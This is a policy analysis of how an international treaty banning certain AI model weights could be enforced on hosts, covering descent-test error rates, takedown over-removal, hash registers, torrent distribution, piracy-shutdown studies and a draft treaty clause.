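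Hugging Face listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. Suppose 1,000 of them descend from a banned model, and a test catches 95% of the descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the other models. The test would catch 950 banned models and miss 50, but it would also flag about 31,920 lawful ones, so only about 2.9% of its flags would be correct.

| Banned descendants | False-alarm rate | Banned models found | Lawful models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
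|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 31,920 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 3,192 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 950 | 319 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 95,000 | 30,930 | 75% |

The last row shows a ban on a whole popular model family. Most flags would be correct because banned models would be common, but the test would still miss 5,000 banned models.

A host could do better by testing only models with the same architecture as the banned one. Descendants usually keep their parent's architecture, which a short configuration file in the repository normally describes. If only 2% of models shared that architecture, the host would test about 64,000. With the same error rates, it would flag about 630 lawful models along with the 950 banned ones, so 60% of flags would be right. The real percentage would probably be lower, because lawful models with the same architecture, some of them from the same developer,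 are more likely than others to resemble the banned one.

New uploads would be easier to screen than the existing catalog. Hugging Face had just over 2.26 million models at the end of 2025, according to TecnoAndroid, so it grew by about 3,100 models a day over the next ten months. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 31 of those a day, which two reviewers could check if each case took half an hour.

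Checking the 32,870 flags from the existing catalog would take about 16,400 hours, or roughly ten people working for a year. The host could avoid that cost by deleting everything the test flagged. Suppose the fine for hosting a banned model is $1 million, and the host has a 10% chance of paying it for any banned model it leaves online. The expected cost of leaving one flagged model up is:

0.029 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $2,900

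Few models made by hobbyists are worth that much to a repository. A host that cared only about money would delete nearly all of them, even though more than 97% would be lawful.

### What hosts do with a doubtful complaint

The best evidence on wrongful removal comes from copyright. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from more than 108 million that a public archive had received over six months. In 4.2% of the sample, the targeted material plainly didn't match the work the sender claimed to own. If the sample was representative, the archive held about 4.5 million such requests. Another 28.4% raised clear questions about their validity, for example because the material might have been fair use.

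Almost all of these requests went to Google's web search, and rightsholders' software had generated many of them. A court might also have upheld many of the claims classed as "questionable". The sample shows how often senders make doubtful claims, but not how often hosts act on them.

Daphne Keller, a lawyer at Stanford, collected evidence that hosts remove more than the law requires in *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws*, a review she first published in 2015 and later updated. Some of the studies she lists tested hosts by sending them invalid complaints. In 2004 the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom posted a text by the 19th-century writer Multatuli with ten internet providers, then complained about it while posing as the copyright owner. Seven removed it, although the copyright had long since expired. In a 2011 study in India,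 Rishabh Dara sent flawed complaints to seven companies, and six removed more than the law required.

These tests were small and are now old, and the hosts had little to lose by deleting the text. A repository would be more careful about deleting a popular model, but it would have much less reason to defend an obscure one, and most of the models that a descent test wrongly flagged would be obscure.

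Later studies found broadly similar results, though they didn't repeat the 2016 design exactly. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren (2018) examined about 10,000 notices that Google received about Israeli websites and found that many were really about something other than copyright. In a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec (2022), participants playing hosts removed too much, and those playing creators complained too rarely.

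Supporters of notice and takedown reply that uploaders can send counter-notices and that the law punishes false claims. But companies told Urban and colleagues that they received few counter-notices, and some had never received one. Uploaders also rarely dispute claims made by YouTube's automated copyright system. In the first half of 2021 they disputed about 0.5% of its roughly 722 million claims, and won about 60% of those disputes, or about 2.2 million.

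These figures could mean that uploaders dispute only the claims that are clearly wrong, in which case nearly all the rest are right. They could also mean that many people with a good case give up because they don't understand the procedure or fear a lawsuit. The 60% success rate doesn't show which explanation is correct, because nobody checked the undisputed claims.

Penalties for false claims are even rarer. The best-known American case is from 2004, when the voting-machine company Diebold agreed to pay $125,000 after using takedown notices against people who had published its internal emails. In 2007, Stephanie Lenz sued Universal Music over a notice against a video of her small child dancing to a Prince song. The Ninth Circuit held that a sender must consider fair use but needs only a sincere belief that the use is unlawful, and the case settled in 2018.

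Such a penalty would do even less to prevent mistaken removals based on a descent test, because the mistake would come from the host's own software and nobody would have made a false claim. An uploader's main protection would be an appeal, which could be harder to win than in a copyright dispute because a person who merged several models from the internet may not know where they all came from.

In Fiala and Husovec's experiment, hosts made fewer mistakes when creators could take a dispute to an independent body and the host had to pay if it lost. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule on fees. A compute ban could use one too, but it would only be a partial remedy, because a host would still compare the fee for a wrongful removal with the much larger fine for leaving a banned model online.

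### Hash lists, name lists and screening

A legislature could give hosts one of three duties, which differ mainly in who does the searching and who bears the errors.

| Duty | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block files on an official hash list | Exact copies, under any name | New derivatives, until the regulator lists them | The regulator's search for derivatives |
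| Remove models that carry a listed name | Derivatives whose uploaders name the original | Derivatives with no stated origin | Lawful models that mention the name |
| Test every upload for descent | Most derivatives, whatever the uploader wrote | 10% to 20%, on Nikolić and colleagues' results | Computing, staff and wrongful removals |

A name list would be almost free to use, but it would depend on uploaders' descriptions. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, cite earlier research showing that most models on Hugging Face lack documentation and that some have badly chosen or wrong names. A name list could also flag the wrong models. One popular upload in October had a name that began with "Qwen3.8-27B" and contained "Fable", the name of a closed Anthropic model. A filter for "Fable" would have flagged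 it, although it appears to be a version of Qwen.

A law could require uploaders to state which model they started from, but uploaders often seem not to follow the upstream license terms that already bind them. In about 15% of the parent-child links that Laufer and colleagues examined, the derivative had a different license from its parent. The new license tended to be looser, sometimes apparently in breach of the original.

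Testing every upload would find many of the derivatives that a name list missed. The host would need the banned weights, or at least measurements taken from them, for comparison. The weights are easy to get if the model is already public, but a developer whose weights had leaked might not want to give every host another copy. The question-based test also requires the host to run each model, which takes eight expensive chips for the largest ones. Comparing weights directly doesn't require running the model.

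Small sites would find screening hardest to afford. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports an interview about hackers' attacks on AI platforms, in which Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, acknowledged that some platforms can't pay for extensive monitoring. One alternative is to let only verified members publish models. Solaiman feared that open-source AI would close itself off just as it had won public support, and Clubic noted that independent researchers and amateurs would find it harder to take part.

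With a hash list, the regulator would have to identify banned models, not the host. The regulator could run descent tests on public models, starting with the most downloaded, have experts check the results, and publish the hash of each confirmed derivative. A host would only have to look for exact matches, so it would have no reason to delete a model that merely resembled a banned one. Uploaders could appeal to the regulator, which would have the evidence. The list would always be some days behind new uploads, and anyone could use it to check that a copy from an obscure site was genuine.

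A hash list also makes a stay-down duty practical, because a host can check each upload against it. With the Zurich researchers' list, for example, Hugging Face could have blocked every unchanged copy of Civitai's deleted models at upload, even if the volunteers had given it a generic name.

Extending stay-down to all versions of a banned model would require hosts to test every upload, and some of those tests would give wrong results. In the EU, this requirement would probably also conflict with the ban on general monitoring. Legislators could instead require hosts to block each derivative once the regulator has listed its hash. If a user quantized a banned model at home and uploaded the result, it would then stay available until the regulator found it and listed its hash.

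## How far would distribution fall if the main hosts refused?

If every large repository deleted each copy of a banned model that the regulator listed, the fall in distribution would depend on how many people had relied on those repositories and how many of them would bother to look elsewhere.

### What passes through Hugging Face

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and other institutions, analyzed Hugging Face's entire download history from June 2020 to August 2025, about 2.2 billion downloads. To limit the effect of automated programs, it counted each user at most once a day for each model and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The cutoff removed more than half of the site's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of the downloads. About 0.15% of the models, 2,875 in total, accounted for almost half of all downloads, so a regulator could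 cover much of the traffic by checking a few thousand popular models.

A compute limit would not affect most of these downloads. In 2025 the median downloaded model had 406 million weights. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.7 × 10^22 operations, less than 0.4% of a limit of 10^25 operations. The average was far higher, at 20.8 billion weights, because some people download very large models.

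The researchers sorted downloads by who made the model, so the figures don't show who downloaded them. Among models released in the year to August 2025, those from Chinese organizations had 17.1% of downloads and those from American organizations had 15.8%. Models from people with no listed affiliation had 33.8%. Three online groups that mostly convert other developers' models into easier-to-run formats together had more than 22%.

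The dataset also covers only Hugging Face, so it doesn't give the site's share of all model downloads, and nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate. Indirect evidence suggests the share is large. Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA Reportedly Makes A $12.9 Billion Power Play To Buy Hugging Face*, calls Hugging Face the largest repository of open weights and the usual source of fast downloads for very large files. The site's software library also has Hugging Face's address written into it as the default, according to noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*. Many programs therefore fetch models from there without the user choosing a host.

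*P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads* (Madduri, 2026) describes Hugging Face and ModelScope as the world's two largest model hubs. Alibaba backs ModelScope, which is the most often mentioned alternative to Hugging Face, according to the software company MindStudio. Kaggle, Google's data science site, and Civitai also host models. The treaty would not bind hosts in countries that had not joined, so ModelScope could go on serving a banned model if China stayed out.

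### What half a terabyte means for sharing

Most people who share models compress them to about 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight. At that size a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes, or 4 × 10^12 bits. On a connection of 100 megabits a second, the download takes:

4 × 10^12 ÷ 10^8 = 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours

A model with 70 billion weights downloads in about 47 minutes. Sending it is harder, because home connections often upload much more slowly than they download. Suppose the sender can upload at 20 megabits a second.

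| Model, at 4 bits per weight | Size | Time to download at 100 megabits a second | Time to upload one copy at 20 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | 35 GB | 47 minutes | 4 hours |
| 1 trillion weights | 500 GB | 11 hours | 56 hours |

Sending the larger model from home to 1,000 people, one after another, would take more than six years. A volunteer could rent a server instead, but if the cloud company charged five cents per gigabyte sent, 10,000 downloads would cost $250,000 for the larger model and $17,500 for the smaller one. Hugging Face pays this cost for its users, but few hobbyists could afford to.

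BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users' computers, removes much of this problem. It splits a file into pieces, and people pass on the pieces they have while downloading the rest, so each downloader adds capacity. If 1,000 people started at the same moment and each uploaded at 20 megabits a second, all of them could in principle have the 500-gigabyte model after about 56 hours. In practice many people stop sharing once they have the file, and a model disappears from the network when nobody with a complete copy is online.

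Large files also delayed film piracy by a few years but did not prevent it. The study *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) explains that people began sharing films later than music because the files were larger and took longer to send. BitTorrent and similar technology made sharing films convenient in the mid-2000s.

An 11-hour download also won't put off someone who can afford the chips to run a trillion-weight model. File size would mostly deter people who could never have run the model, though some of them may store it anyway. A blogger whom Qazinform quoted in November 2026 advised readers to save compressed copies of large models even if their computers couldn't run them yet.

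### Torrents of open models

A torrent is a small file or link that a BitTorrent program uses to find the people who hold pieces of a larger file. Several websites now list torrents of AI models. According to Daily News' *Torrenting and P2P networks emerge as legal, decentralized alternatives*, open-source developers turned to torrents because they feared that Nvidia would change Hugging Face's terms or remove content after buying it. Daily News appears to consist of automated summaries, so this is weak evidence of how many did so.

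Some of these projects are older than the purchase. One torrent index was running by July 2026, weeks before reports of the deal. In June, AI-Radar's *Noema Atlas* described a network for sharing weights directly between users' machines, and presented it as a response to a government restricting certain models, such as Chinese ones. The network's designers were therefore already preparing for something close to a treaty ban.

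Sharing an open model by torrent is usually lawful today because the license permits it. Companies use related methods inside their own data centers, where hundreds of machines may need the same model and can copy it from one another instead of each downloading it. A state that tried to ban peer-to-peer copying itself, and not just the sharing of prohibited files, would disrupt these ordinary uses.

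Some of the torrents still depend on Hugging Face. Daily News' *Torrenting emerges as a legal, decentralized alternative for downloading AI models* describes an index that packages Hugging Face's models as torrents and uses the site's own servers as "webseeds", ordinary web servers that supply pieces of a file alongside other users. The index's operator also stores the addresses of files on Hugging Face's delivery network, according to Daily News' *Llama.garden Introduces BitTorrent and Web Seeds for Decentralized LLM Distribution*. If Hugging Face deleted a model, its torrent would lose that source and would work only if enough volunteers already had the complete file and kept sharing it.

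Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises links that "can never be taken down". No single company can delete a file that many people hold, but nobody can guarantee that any of them will keep sharing it. A court could also order internet access providers to block Pirate Face's index, which is a website. Judging by their names, the models that it had listed most recently in September were mostly small, and the largest had 67 billion weights.

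PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that a members-only index had 33 entries totaling about 936 gigabytes on November 30, 2026. Hugging Face lists almost 100,000 times as many models. Thirty of the index's entries were versions of Qwen, and 23 were modified to remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. The average entry was about 28 gigabytes. A trillion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight would take up about 500 gigabytes, which would increase the size of the collection by more than half.

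The index's operators give members four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy exists, presumably because they worry about losing it. Every file matched the hash of the original on Hugging Face, so members could trust that nobody had tampered with it. Members were storing spare copies in case Hugging Face removed the models. All the original repositories were still available there on December 1, so few people would have needed the copies yet.

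Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, answered the calls to save copies by saying that the company wasn't going anywhere, and Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to every developer. If those assurances hold, most people will have no reason to learn to use torrents. A treaty would give them one, and negotiations usually take long enough for anyone who wanted a threatened model to download it first, as Civitai's users did.

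### Two pirate sites that closed

No government has yet made the main hosts drop a popular model, so the best evidence of what users would do comes from film piracy.

On June 8, 2011, German police seized kino.to, a site that linked to unlicensed films and television programs. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me if You Can*, studied the effects using records of every website that 20,000 people visited during 2011, with 5,000 each in Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. Almost nobody outside Germany used kino.to, so the researchers could use the other three countries to estimate how Germans' habits would have changed without the raid.

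Before it closed, kino.to received about 79% of German visits to unlicensed streaming sites. Its former users then made about 27% fewer visits to such sites than expected from the comparison, so most of their activity moved to other unlicensed sites. The drop was largest in the first five weeks. By the end of the year, total visits had almost returned to their earlier level, although kino.to's former users still made fewer than before.

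Aguiar and colleagues also give a fall of 4.5% for Germany as a whole. Only 16.9% of the German group had visited kino.to, and a 27% fall among them would lower the group's average by about 4.6%. The 4.5% figure is therefore mostly the same effect averaged over a group in which most people never used the site. The 27% figure is a better guide to what a banned host's users would do.

The 43% of kino.to's users who had visited other pirate sites before the raid increased their visits to those sites more than people who had used only kino.to. News of the raid also attracted people who had never used kino.to. Those who read about it increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%, mainly after reading articles that named alternatives or suggested that viewers wouldn't be prosecuted. The sample included only about 100 such people, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

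In the six months after the raid, an existing competitor and a new site each took about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. A regulator would have had to act against many sites to repeat the effect.

The raid may have failed partly because kino.to stored few of the films itself. A court could trace only about 1% of the site's 1.3 million links to storage sites that kino.to owned. The other files stayed online, so rivals could link to the same copies. Hugging Face stores the weights itself, so deleting them there would remove the files as well as the links.

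Megaupload is a closer comparison because it stored files on its own servers. The US Justice Department shut it down on January 19, 2012. At the time, it held about 25 petabytes of users' files, many of them films, and reportedly accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. Danaher and Smith obtained weekly figures from three studios for digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries. They compared countries where many people had used Megaupload, such as Spain (17% of internet users), with countries where few had, such as the United States (under 2%).

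After Megaupload was shut down, sales rose more in countries where it had been popular. Danaher and Smith estimated that the shutdown increased the studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5% over the next 18 weeks. They found no similar pattern in the same season a year later, which makes a seasonal explanation less likely. The effect showed no clear sign of fading within the 18 weeks, but they did not measure it after that.

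The study measured sales, not piracy, so its results don't show how much file sharing fell. The extra sales were also small compared with the number of people who lost access. About 24 million people in the 12 countries had visited Megaupload or its sister site in the month before the shutdown. Even on the highest estimates, the shutdown led to about 66,000 additional purchases and rentals a week, or one for every 360 visitors. The sales figures cover only three studios, and some visitors probably bought other things, but many must have found the films elsewhere or done without.

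The shutdown also frightened other file-hosting companies into changing their policies, so the result reflects more than the loss of one site. An early version of another study, covering 1,344 films in 49 countries, found that the shutdown may have slightly reduced box-office revenue overall, with gains only for the biggest releases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Research*. One explanation is that people who watched smaller films illegally had recommended them to friends.

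### Which users would give up

Casual users would probably abandon a banned model more readily than kino.to's users abandoned pirated films. In 2011 Germans had few convenient ways to pay for films online, and Aguiar and colleagues suggest that better and cheaper services would have persuaded more people to switch. Someone who couldn't find a banned model on Hugging Face could download a weaker lawful one there for free. The difference in quality might matter little for summarizing documents or writing simple code.

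Businesses would have even more reason to stop. More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, according to Nvidia. Few would risk building a product on illegal weights from a torrent, because their customers or auditors might find out.

The users who most worry a regulator want a particular ability that lawful models lack, and they may need only one copy. Suppose a million people would have downloaded a model, 1,000 of them determined to have it and the rest casual users. If the hosts' refusal stopped 95% of the casual users but only 10% of the determined ones, downloads would fall by about 95%, from 1,000,000 to about 51,000. However, 900 of the 1,000 determined users would still have the model.

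Both percentages are guesses, but total downloads would be a poor measure of safety under any plausible pair. If the danger comes from widespread careless use, such as fraud by people with little skill, a 95% fall helps a great deal. If it comes from one competent group building a weapon, the fall helps much less, because that group is likely to be among the 900.

Losing casual users would also make the model harder for determined users to get and use. A torrent stays available because enough people keep sharing it, and most of those people are not criminals. Volunteers who compress models for ordinary computers would have less reason to work on one they couldn't publish on a major site. A determined group with its own engineers could manage without these volunteers, but a person with no technical training might not.

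Refusal would reduce distribution most for a model published after the ban took effect, because few people would have a copy yet. Hosts would have a few hours to remove a new trillion-weight model before most home users finished downloading it. A person on a 100-megabit connection would have less than a fifth of it after two hours. Someone with a rented server and a 10-gigabit connection could download the whole file in about seven minutes, if the host sent it that fast, and could then share it with everyone else.

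## What would a treaty have to require of its parties?

A file that one country bans can stay online on a server in another. A treaty could narrow that gap by committing many governments to the same ban. But the published drafts of AI treaties deal mainly with training, and none contains a specific rule for companies that host weights.

### Published weights in the draft treaties

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Article IV would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, but no article would stop anyone from publishing, hosting or downloading weights. They counted 50 to 100 models that already exceeded the limit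 in mid-2025, and thought it wasn't feasible to keep people from using those with open weights.

The draft agreement would instead limit further training of any model that predates it to 10^23 operations. Someone who downloaded a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could no longer legally add another 10^24. The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 such chips take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, a group could exceed the 10^23 limit in private after about 73 days.

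Article VIII does forbid governments to fund, host, publish or otherwise assist or share "Banned Research", but that means research on better training methods and chips, not weights as such. Among steps governments could take now, Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China agree on standards for open weights relating to biological and similar weapons, but they give no details.

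They concentrate on training because the aim is to stop dangerous models before anyone makes them, and because controls on running models would be more invasive. A government that discovered an illegal training run would have to report and halt it. But if the run had finished and the weights were online, no article would specifically oblige the government to have them removed.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a much broader ban, under which governments would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems trained with more than 10^24 operations. A repository that stores weights and sends them to users arguably possesses and transfers the system, so the ban could cover hosts, although Miotti doesn't mention them. It would also cover anyone with a copy at home, even of a model released before the treaty,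 because the draft has no exception for earlier releases. DeepSeek's R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 operations, would become illegal to own.

Governments would review the limit every year, and Miotti expects them to lower it as algorithms improve. Each reduction would make more models illegal. The draft sets a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 operations, above which anyone developing or using a system must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security rules. The threshold is so low that even the median model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 would exceed it if its developer had trained it on a trillion tokens, which would take about 2.4 × 10^21 operations. Anonymous downloads would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

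Miotti's draft would also require emergency plans to stop a dangerous model from spreading. His example is withdrawing access to a model that customers use through its developer's servers. Anthropic did this with two models in June 2026, but nobody can withdraw access to published weights.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers could exceed a compute threshold only if public auditors judged the model's risks acceptable. Otherwise, governments would have to ensure a pause. Cloud companies would verify their customers' identities and report how much compute each customer used. These checks are meant to find people training models, and the proposal doesn't cover a model that auditors judge too risky after its developer has published it.

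### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds governments, which normally have to pass laws before it creates duties for companies. As Scher and colleagues note, Congress passed a statute in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention and amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Miotti's proposed treaty would leave governments to take "appropriate measures" to enforce it. Under such a loose duty, one country might fine hosts heavily while another only sent them warning letters, and a host could move to the more lenient country.

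The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001), which the United States and the United Kingdom have joined, is more specific. Article 9 requires governments to criminalize offering or distributing child sexual abuse material through computers when done intentionally and without right. Governments can opt out of some parts, including the offense of possession. Article 12 requires them to make companies liable when someone in a leading position commits one of the convention's crimes for the company's benefit, or when poor supervision lets an employee do so. Each government can choose criminal, civil or administrative liability.

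This is a good precedent for a treaty that makes a type of file illegal, but a weaker one for host liability. According to the convention's official commentary, a company isn't liable merely because a customer committed a crime on its system, and it doesn't have to monitor its users to avoid criminal liability. The convention requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties but sets no minimum, and gives hosts no deadline for removing anything.

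### One hour to remove terrorist content

Unlike the cybercrime convention, the EU's regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, sets a deadline. An authority in any member state can order a host that serves people in the EU to remove terrorist content throughout the EU within one hour. The regulation isn't a treaty, but it requires all 27 member states to give an authority this power.

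An authority must normally explain the procedure at least 12 hours before sending its first order to a host. A host is excused if it can't comply for reasons outside its control. When the order comes from another country, the host's home authority can review it within 72 hours. A host that systematically or persistently disobeys orders can face a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Material published for education, journalism, art or research doesn't count as terrorist content.

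The European Commission reported that six member states had issued at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023, about 18 a month across the EU, and that most had led to quick removal. Authorities also send informal requests, which hosts are free to refuse.

One-hour removal orders can work, at least in small numbers. But terrorist videos are an easy case, because large platforms already prohibit them and few customers complain when they are removed. A host would lose more by deleting a popular open model, and its lawyers would examine the order more closely.

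A one-hour deadline also leaves no time to ask a judge before complying. France's Constitutional Council rejected a one-hour rule in a 2020 law partly for this reason. In 2022 it accepted the French law that implements the EU regulation. That law requires a court to rule on a challenge within 72 hours.

### Trade agreements that protect hosts

Some treaties require governments to shield hosts. Article 19.17 of the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, is an international version of Section 230. It bars the three governments from treating an online service as the creator of its users' information when they decide who is liable for harm that the information causes. It also protects services that remove material voluntarily and in good faith. The 2019 digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan has a similar rule.

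Article 19.17 has exceptions, most of them similar to those in Section 230. It doesn't apply to intellectual property measures, prevent a government from enforcing criminal law, or stop a service from obeying a specific, lawful order from a law enforcement authority. An annex treats the 2018 US sex-trafficking law as compatible with the agreement.

Canada could therefore make it a crime to knowingly host banned weights. A civil fine for the same conduct would be easier to challenge, because it isn't criminal law and could amount to holding the host responsible for a user's file. Canada could answer that the fine punishes the host's own refusal to obey an order. It could also rely on Article 32.2, which lets each government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security.

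Negotiators could avoid the dispute by stating in the AI treaty that it prevails over earlier trade agreements. This would work between countries that had joined both, but if Japan stayed out of the AI treaty, it would keep its rights under its trade agreement with the United States.

### A model clause

Negotiators could put a rule on hosts in the main treaty or in a later protocol. Scholefield and colleagues describe framework conventions, such as the UN climate convention, in which governments accept broad duties first and negotiate specific ones later. Either way, the rule could read as follows, where "Technical Body" means the international office that runs the treaty.

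1. The Technical Body shall keep a public register of banned weights. Each entry shall name the model, give the hash of every known file and summarize the evidence.
2. Each Party shall make it unlawful to knowingly distribute registered weights to the public, or to run them for the public.
3. Each Party shall empower an authority to order hosts to remove registered files. A host shall comply within one hour, or within 24 hours if it has fewer than 50 staff or has never received such an order.
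4. Hosts with 50 or more staff shall block uploads whose hashes are in the register. No Party shall require hosts to investigate other files.
5. A host is liable only if it knows that a file is registered. An order or a matching hash gives it that knowledge.
6. The maximum fine for a host that breaks these rules shall be at least €1 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
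7. Uploaders and hosts may challenge an entry or an order in court. The court shall rule within 14 days, and the file shall stay offline until then. A host that removes a file in good faith owes the uploader nothing.
8. These rules do not apply to governments testing registered weights, or to researchers with a license, if the public cannot obtain the files from them. Possessing a copy is not in itself an offense.
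9. Each Party shall apply these rules to other intermediaries as an annex provides.

### Who keeps the register

With the register, hosts do not have to work out how much compute went into a model. Even the drafts count operations differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues use the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a run of 8 × 10^23 32-bit operations would be lawful under Miotti's limit, but it would count as 1.6 × 10^24 operations under Scher and colleagues' limit and be illegal.

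Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed in a table the ships that each country had to scrap. A treaty on model weights could likewise list the existing models it bans, and any older model left off the list would stay lawful even if it exceeded the limit. Negotiators would then not have to choose between MIRI's approach, which leaves every existing model available, and Miotti's, which bans all those above the limit.

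The list of original models might be short, but the Technical Body would also have to find and add their derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000 of them. If each had ten files, listing them would take 1.7 million hashes of 32 bytes, or about 54 megabytes, which any host could download in seconds. Finding the derivatives would take far more work than distributing the register.

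The harder question is who decides which models go on the list. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would start as the only members of an Executive Council, and either could veto the technical office's decisions. Each could therefore keep its own country's models off the list. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the same MIRI text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a council of 15 that decides most questions by simple majority. The council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members.

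Both versions let the head of the technical office change compute limits immediately in an emergency, but a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. An entry in the register could instead take effect at once and stand unless a majority of the council rejects it. World Trade Organization members set an even higher bar for rejection, adopting a dispute panel's report unless they all agree to reject it.

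The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms. A register with a veto would be weaker, but it could still cover models that neither government wanted online, such as those trained illegally in a third country.

### Knowledge, deadlines and fines

The clause makes hosts liable only for what they know about, partly because strict liability would be constitutionally doubtful in the United States. It otherwise relies on a British offense, but that offense doesn't settle whether a complaint gives a host knowledge. Under the clause, an order or a matching hash clearly would, but an ordinary complaint from a member of the public would not, so nobody could force a removal by sending a doubtful accusation.

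The one-hour deadline comes from the EU regulation. On a 100-megabit connection, a person can download 45 gigabytes in an hour, or 9% of a trillion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight. In 24 hours the same person could download the whole model twice. The deadline hardly matters for a model with 70 billion weights, which a person could download within the hour. Most of the delay would probably come before the order, while the Technical Body checked its evidence.

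Small hosts get longer to comply with removal orders because a site run by two volunteers can't always have someone awake. They are also exempt from checking uploads, although hash matching costs little. This exemption creates a loophole because people could move banned models to small sites, where the authority would have to order removals one file at a time.

If the treaty set a minimum for each country's maximum fine, governments could not compete to attract hosts by offering token penalties. Courts could still impose less for an honest mistake. A repository with a turnover of $200 million would face a fine of up to $8 million. If carrying a popular model earned it $50,000 a year, it would break even at a yearly chance of about 0.6% of paying the full amount. The €1 million minimum is for companies with little turnover, though it would not deter an anonymous volunteer with no assets.

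### Appeals and exemptions

American copyright law has hosts restore a file if the uploader objects. That would be a poor rule for weights, since a file that comes back for a week may spread to thousands of people. The clause instead keeps the file offline while a court considers the objection, and gives the court only 14 days to rule. Judges would need to see the evidence for putting a model on the international register, and some of it might come from intelligence agencies that don't want to disclose it. If a government could not show a judge enough evidence, it would have to let the file back online in its own country, even if the model stayed on the register.

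A general exemption for research would defeat the ban, since almost anyone who uploads a model can call it research. The clause therefore exempts only licensed researchers, and only while the files stay private. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a technical office could let some activities, such as safety evaluations and medical technology, exceed the training limit. The same office could license research on registered weights.

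Governments would insist on an exemption for their own laboratories, and possibly for their armed forces. The clause exempts testing. Armed forces that kept the weights on their own computers wouldn't need an exemption, because the clause bans only distributing registered weights to the public or running them for the public. To limit secret military use, negotiators would have to rely on the treaty's rules on chips. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive inspection of sensitive sites.

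The clause leaves possession unpunished because many people may have downloaded a model while doing so was lawful. Police could hardly search every disk, and trying to would turn ordinary users against the treaty.

### Which companies the annex would cover

The EU regulation on terrorist content applies to hosts and largely leaves out companies that only cache or transmit data. An AI treaty could cover those companies too, but each company's duties should match what it can control.

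| Company | Duty |
|---|---|
| Model repository or cloud storage provider | Remove registered files and, if it has 50 or more staff, block matching uploads |
| Cloud company that loads models for customers | Check each model file against the register before running it |
| Cloud company that rents out bare servers | Cut off a public service that runs registered weights, after an order |
| CDN | Stop delivering a registered file, or a site that mainly offers such files, after an order |
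| Access provider or domain name resolver | Block a site that mainly offers registered weights, after a court order |

Limiting blocking to sites that mainly offer registered weights protects general repositories. Without this limit, an authority could make every model on Hugging Face unreachable because of one file. But a large foreign repository with mostly lawful models would also escape blocking, even if it openly refused to remove banned ones.

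Governments could use trade to put pressure on such a repository's home country. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Trager and others for an international body that would certify countries that meet AI standards. Certified countries would then restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms.

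### What the United States would have to change

Either the Senate would have to approve the treaty by a two-thirds majority, or both houses would have to approve it as an ordinary law. Congress would also need to make it a federal crime to knowingly distribute registered weights. Neither Section 230 nor the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada would block prosecutions for that crime. If Congress also wanted a regulator to impose civil fines, it should write an explicit exception to Section 230.

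The statute should require an American agency to adopt each entry in the register before the entry binds anyone in the United States. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to enforce decisions that the parties to the Montreal Protocol had made after the United States ratified it. The court doubted that Congress could have delegated such lawmaking to an international body. An agency decision would avoid that problem, and uploaders could challenge it in an American court.

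The United States would probably also insist on a reservation, a formal statement that it doesn't accept part of a treaty. When it ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it used one to decline any duty to restrict speech that its Constitution protects. A similar reservation would let the United States stay in the treaty even if its courts struck down part of the ban.

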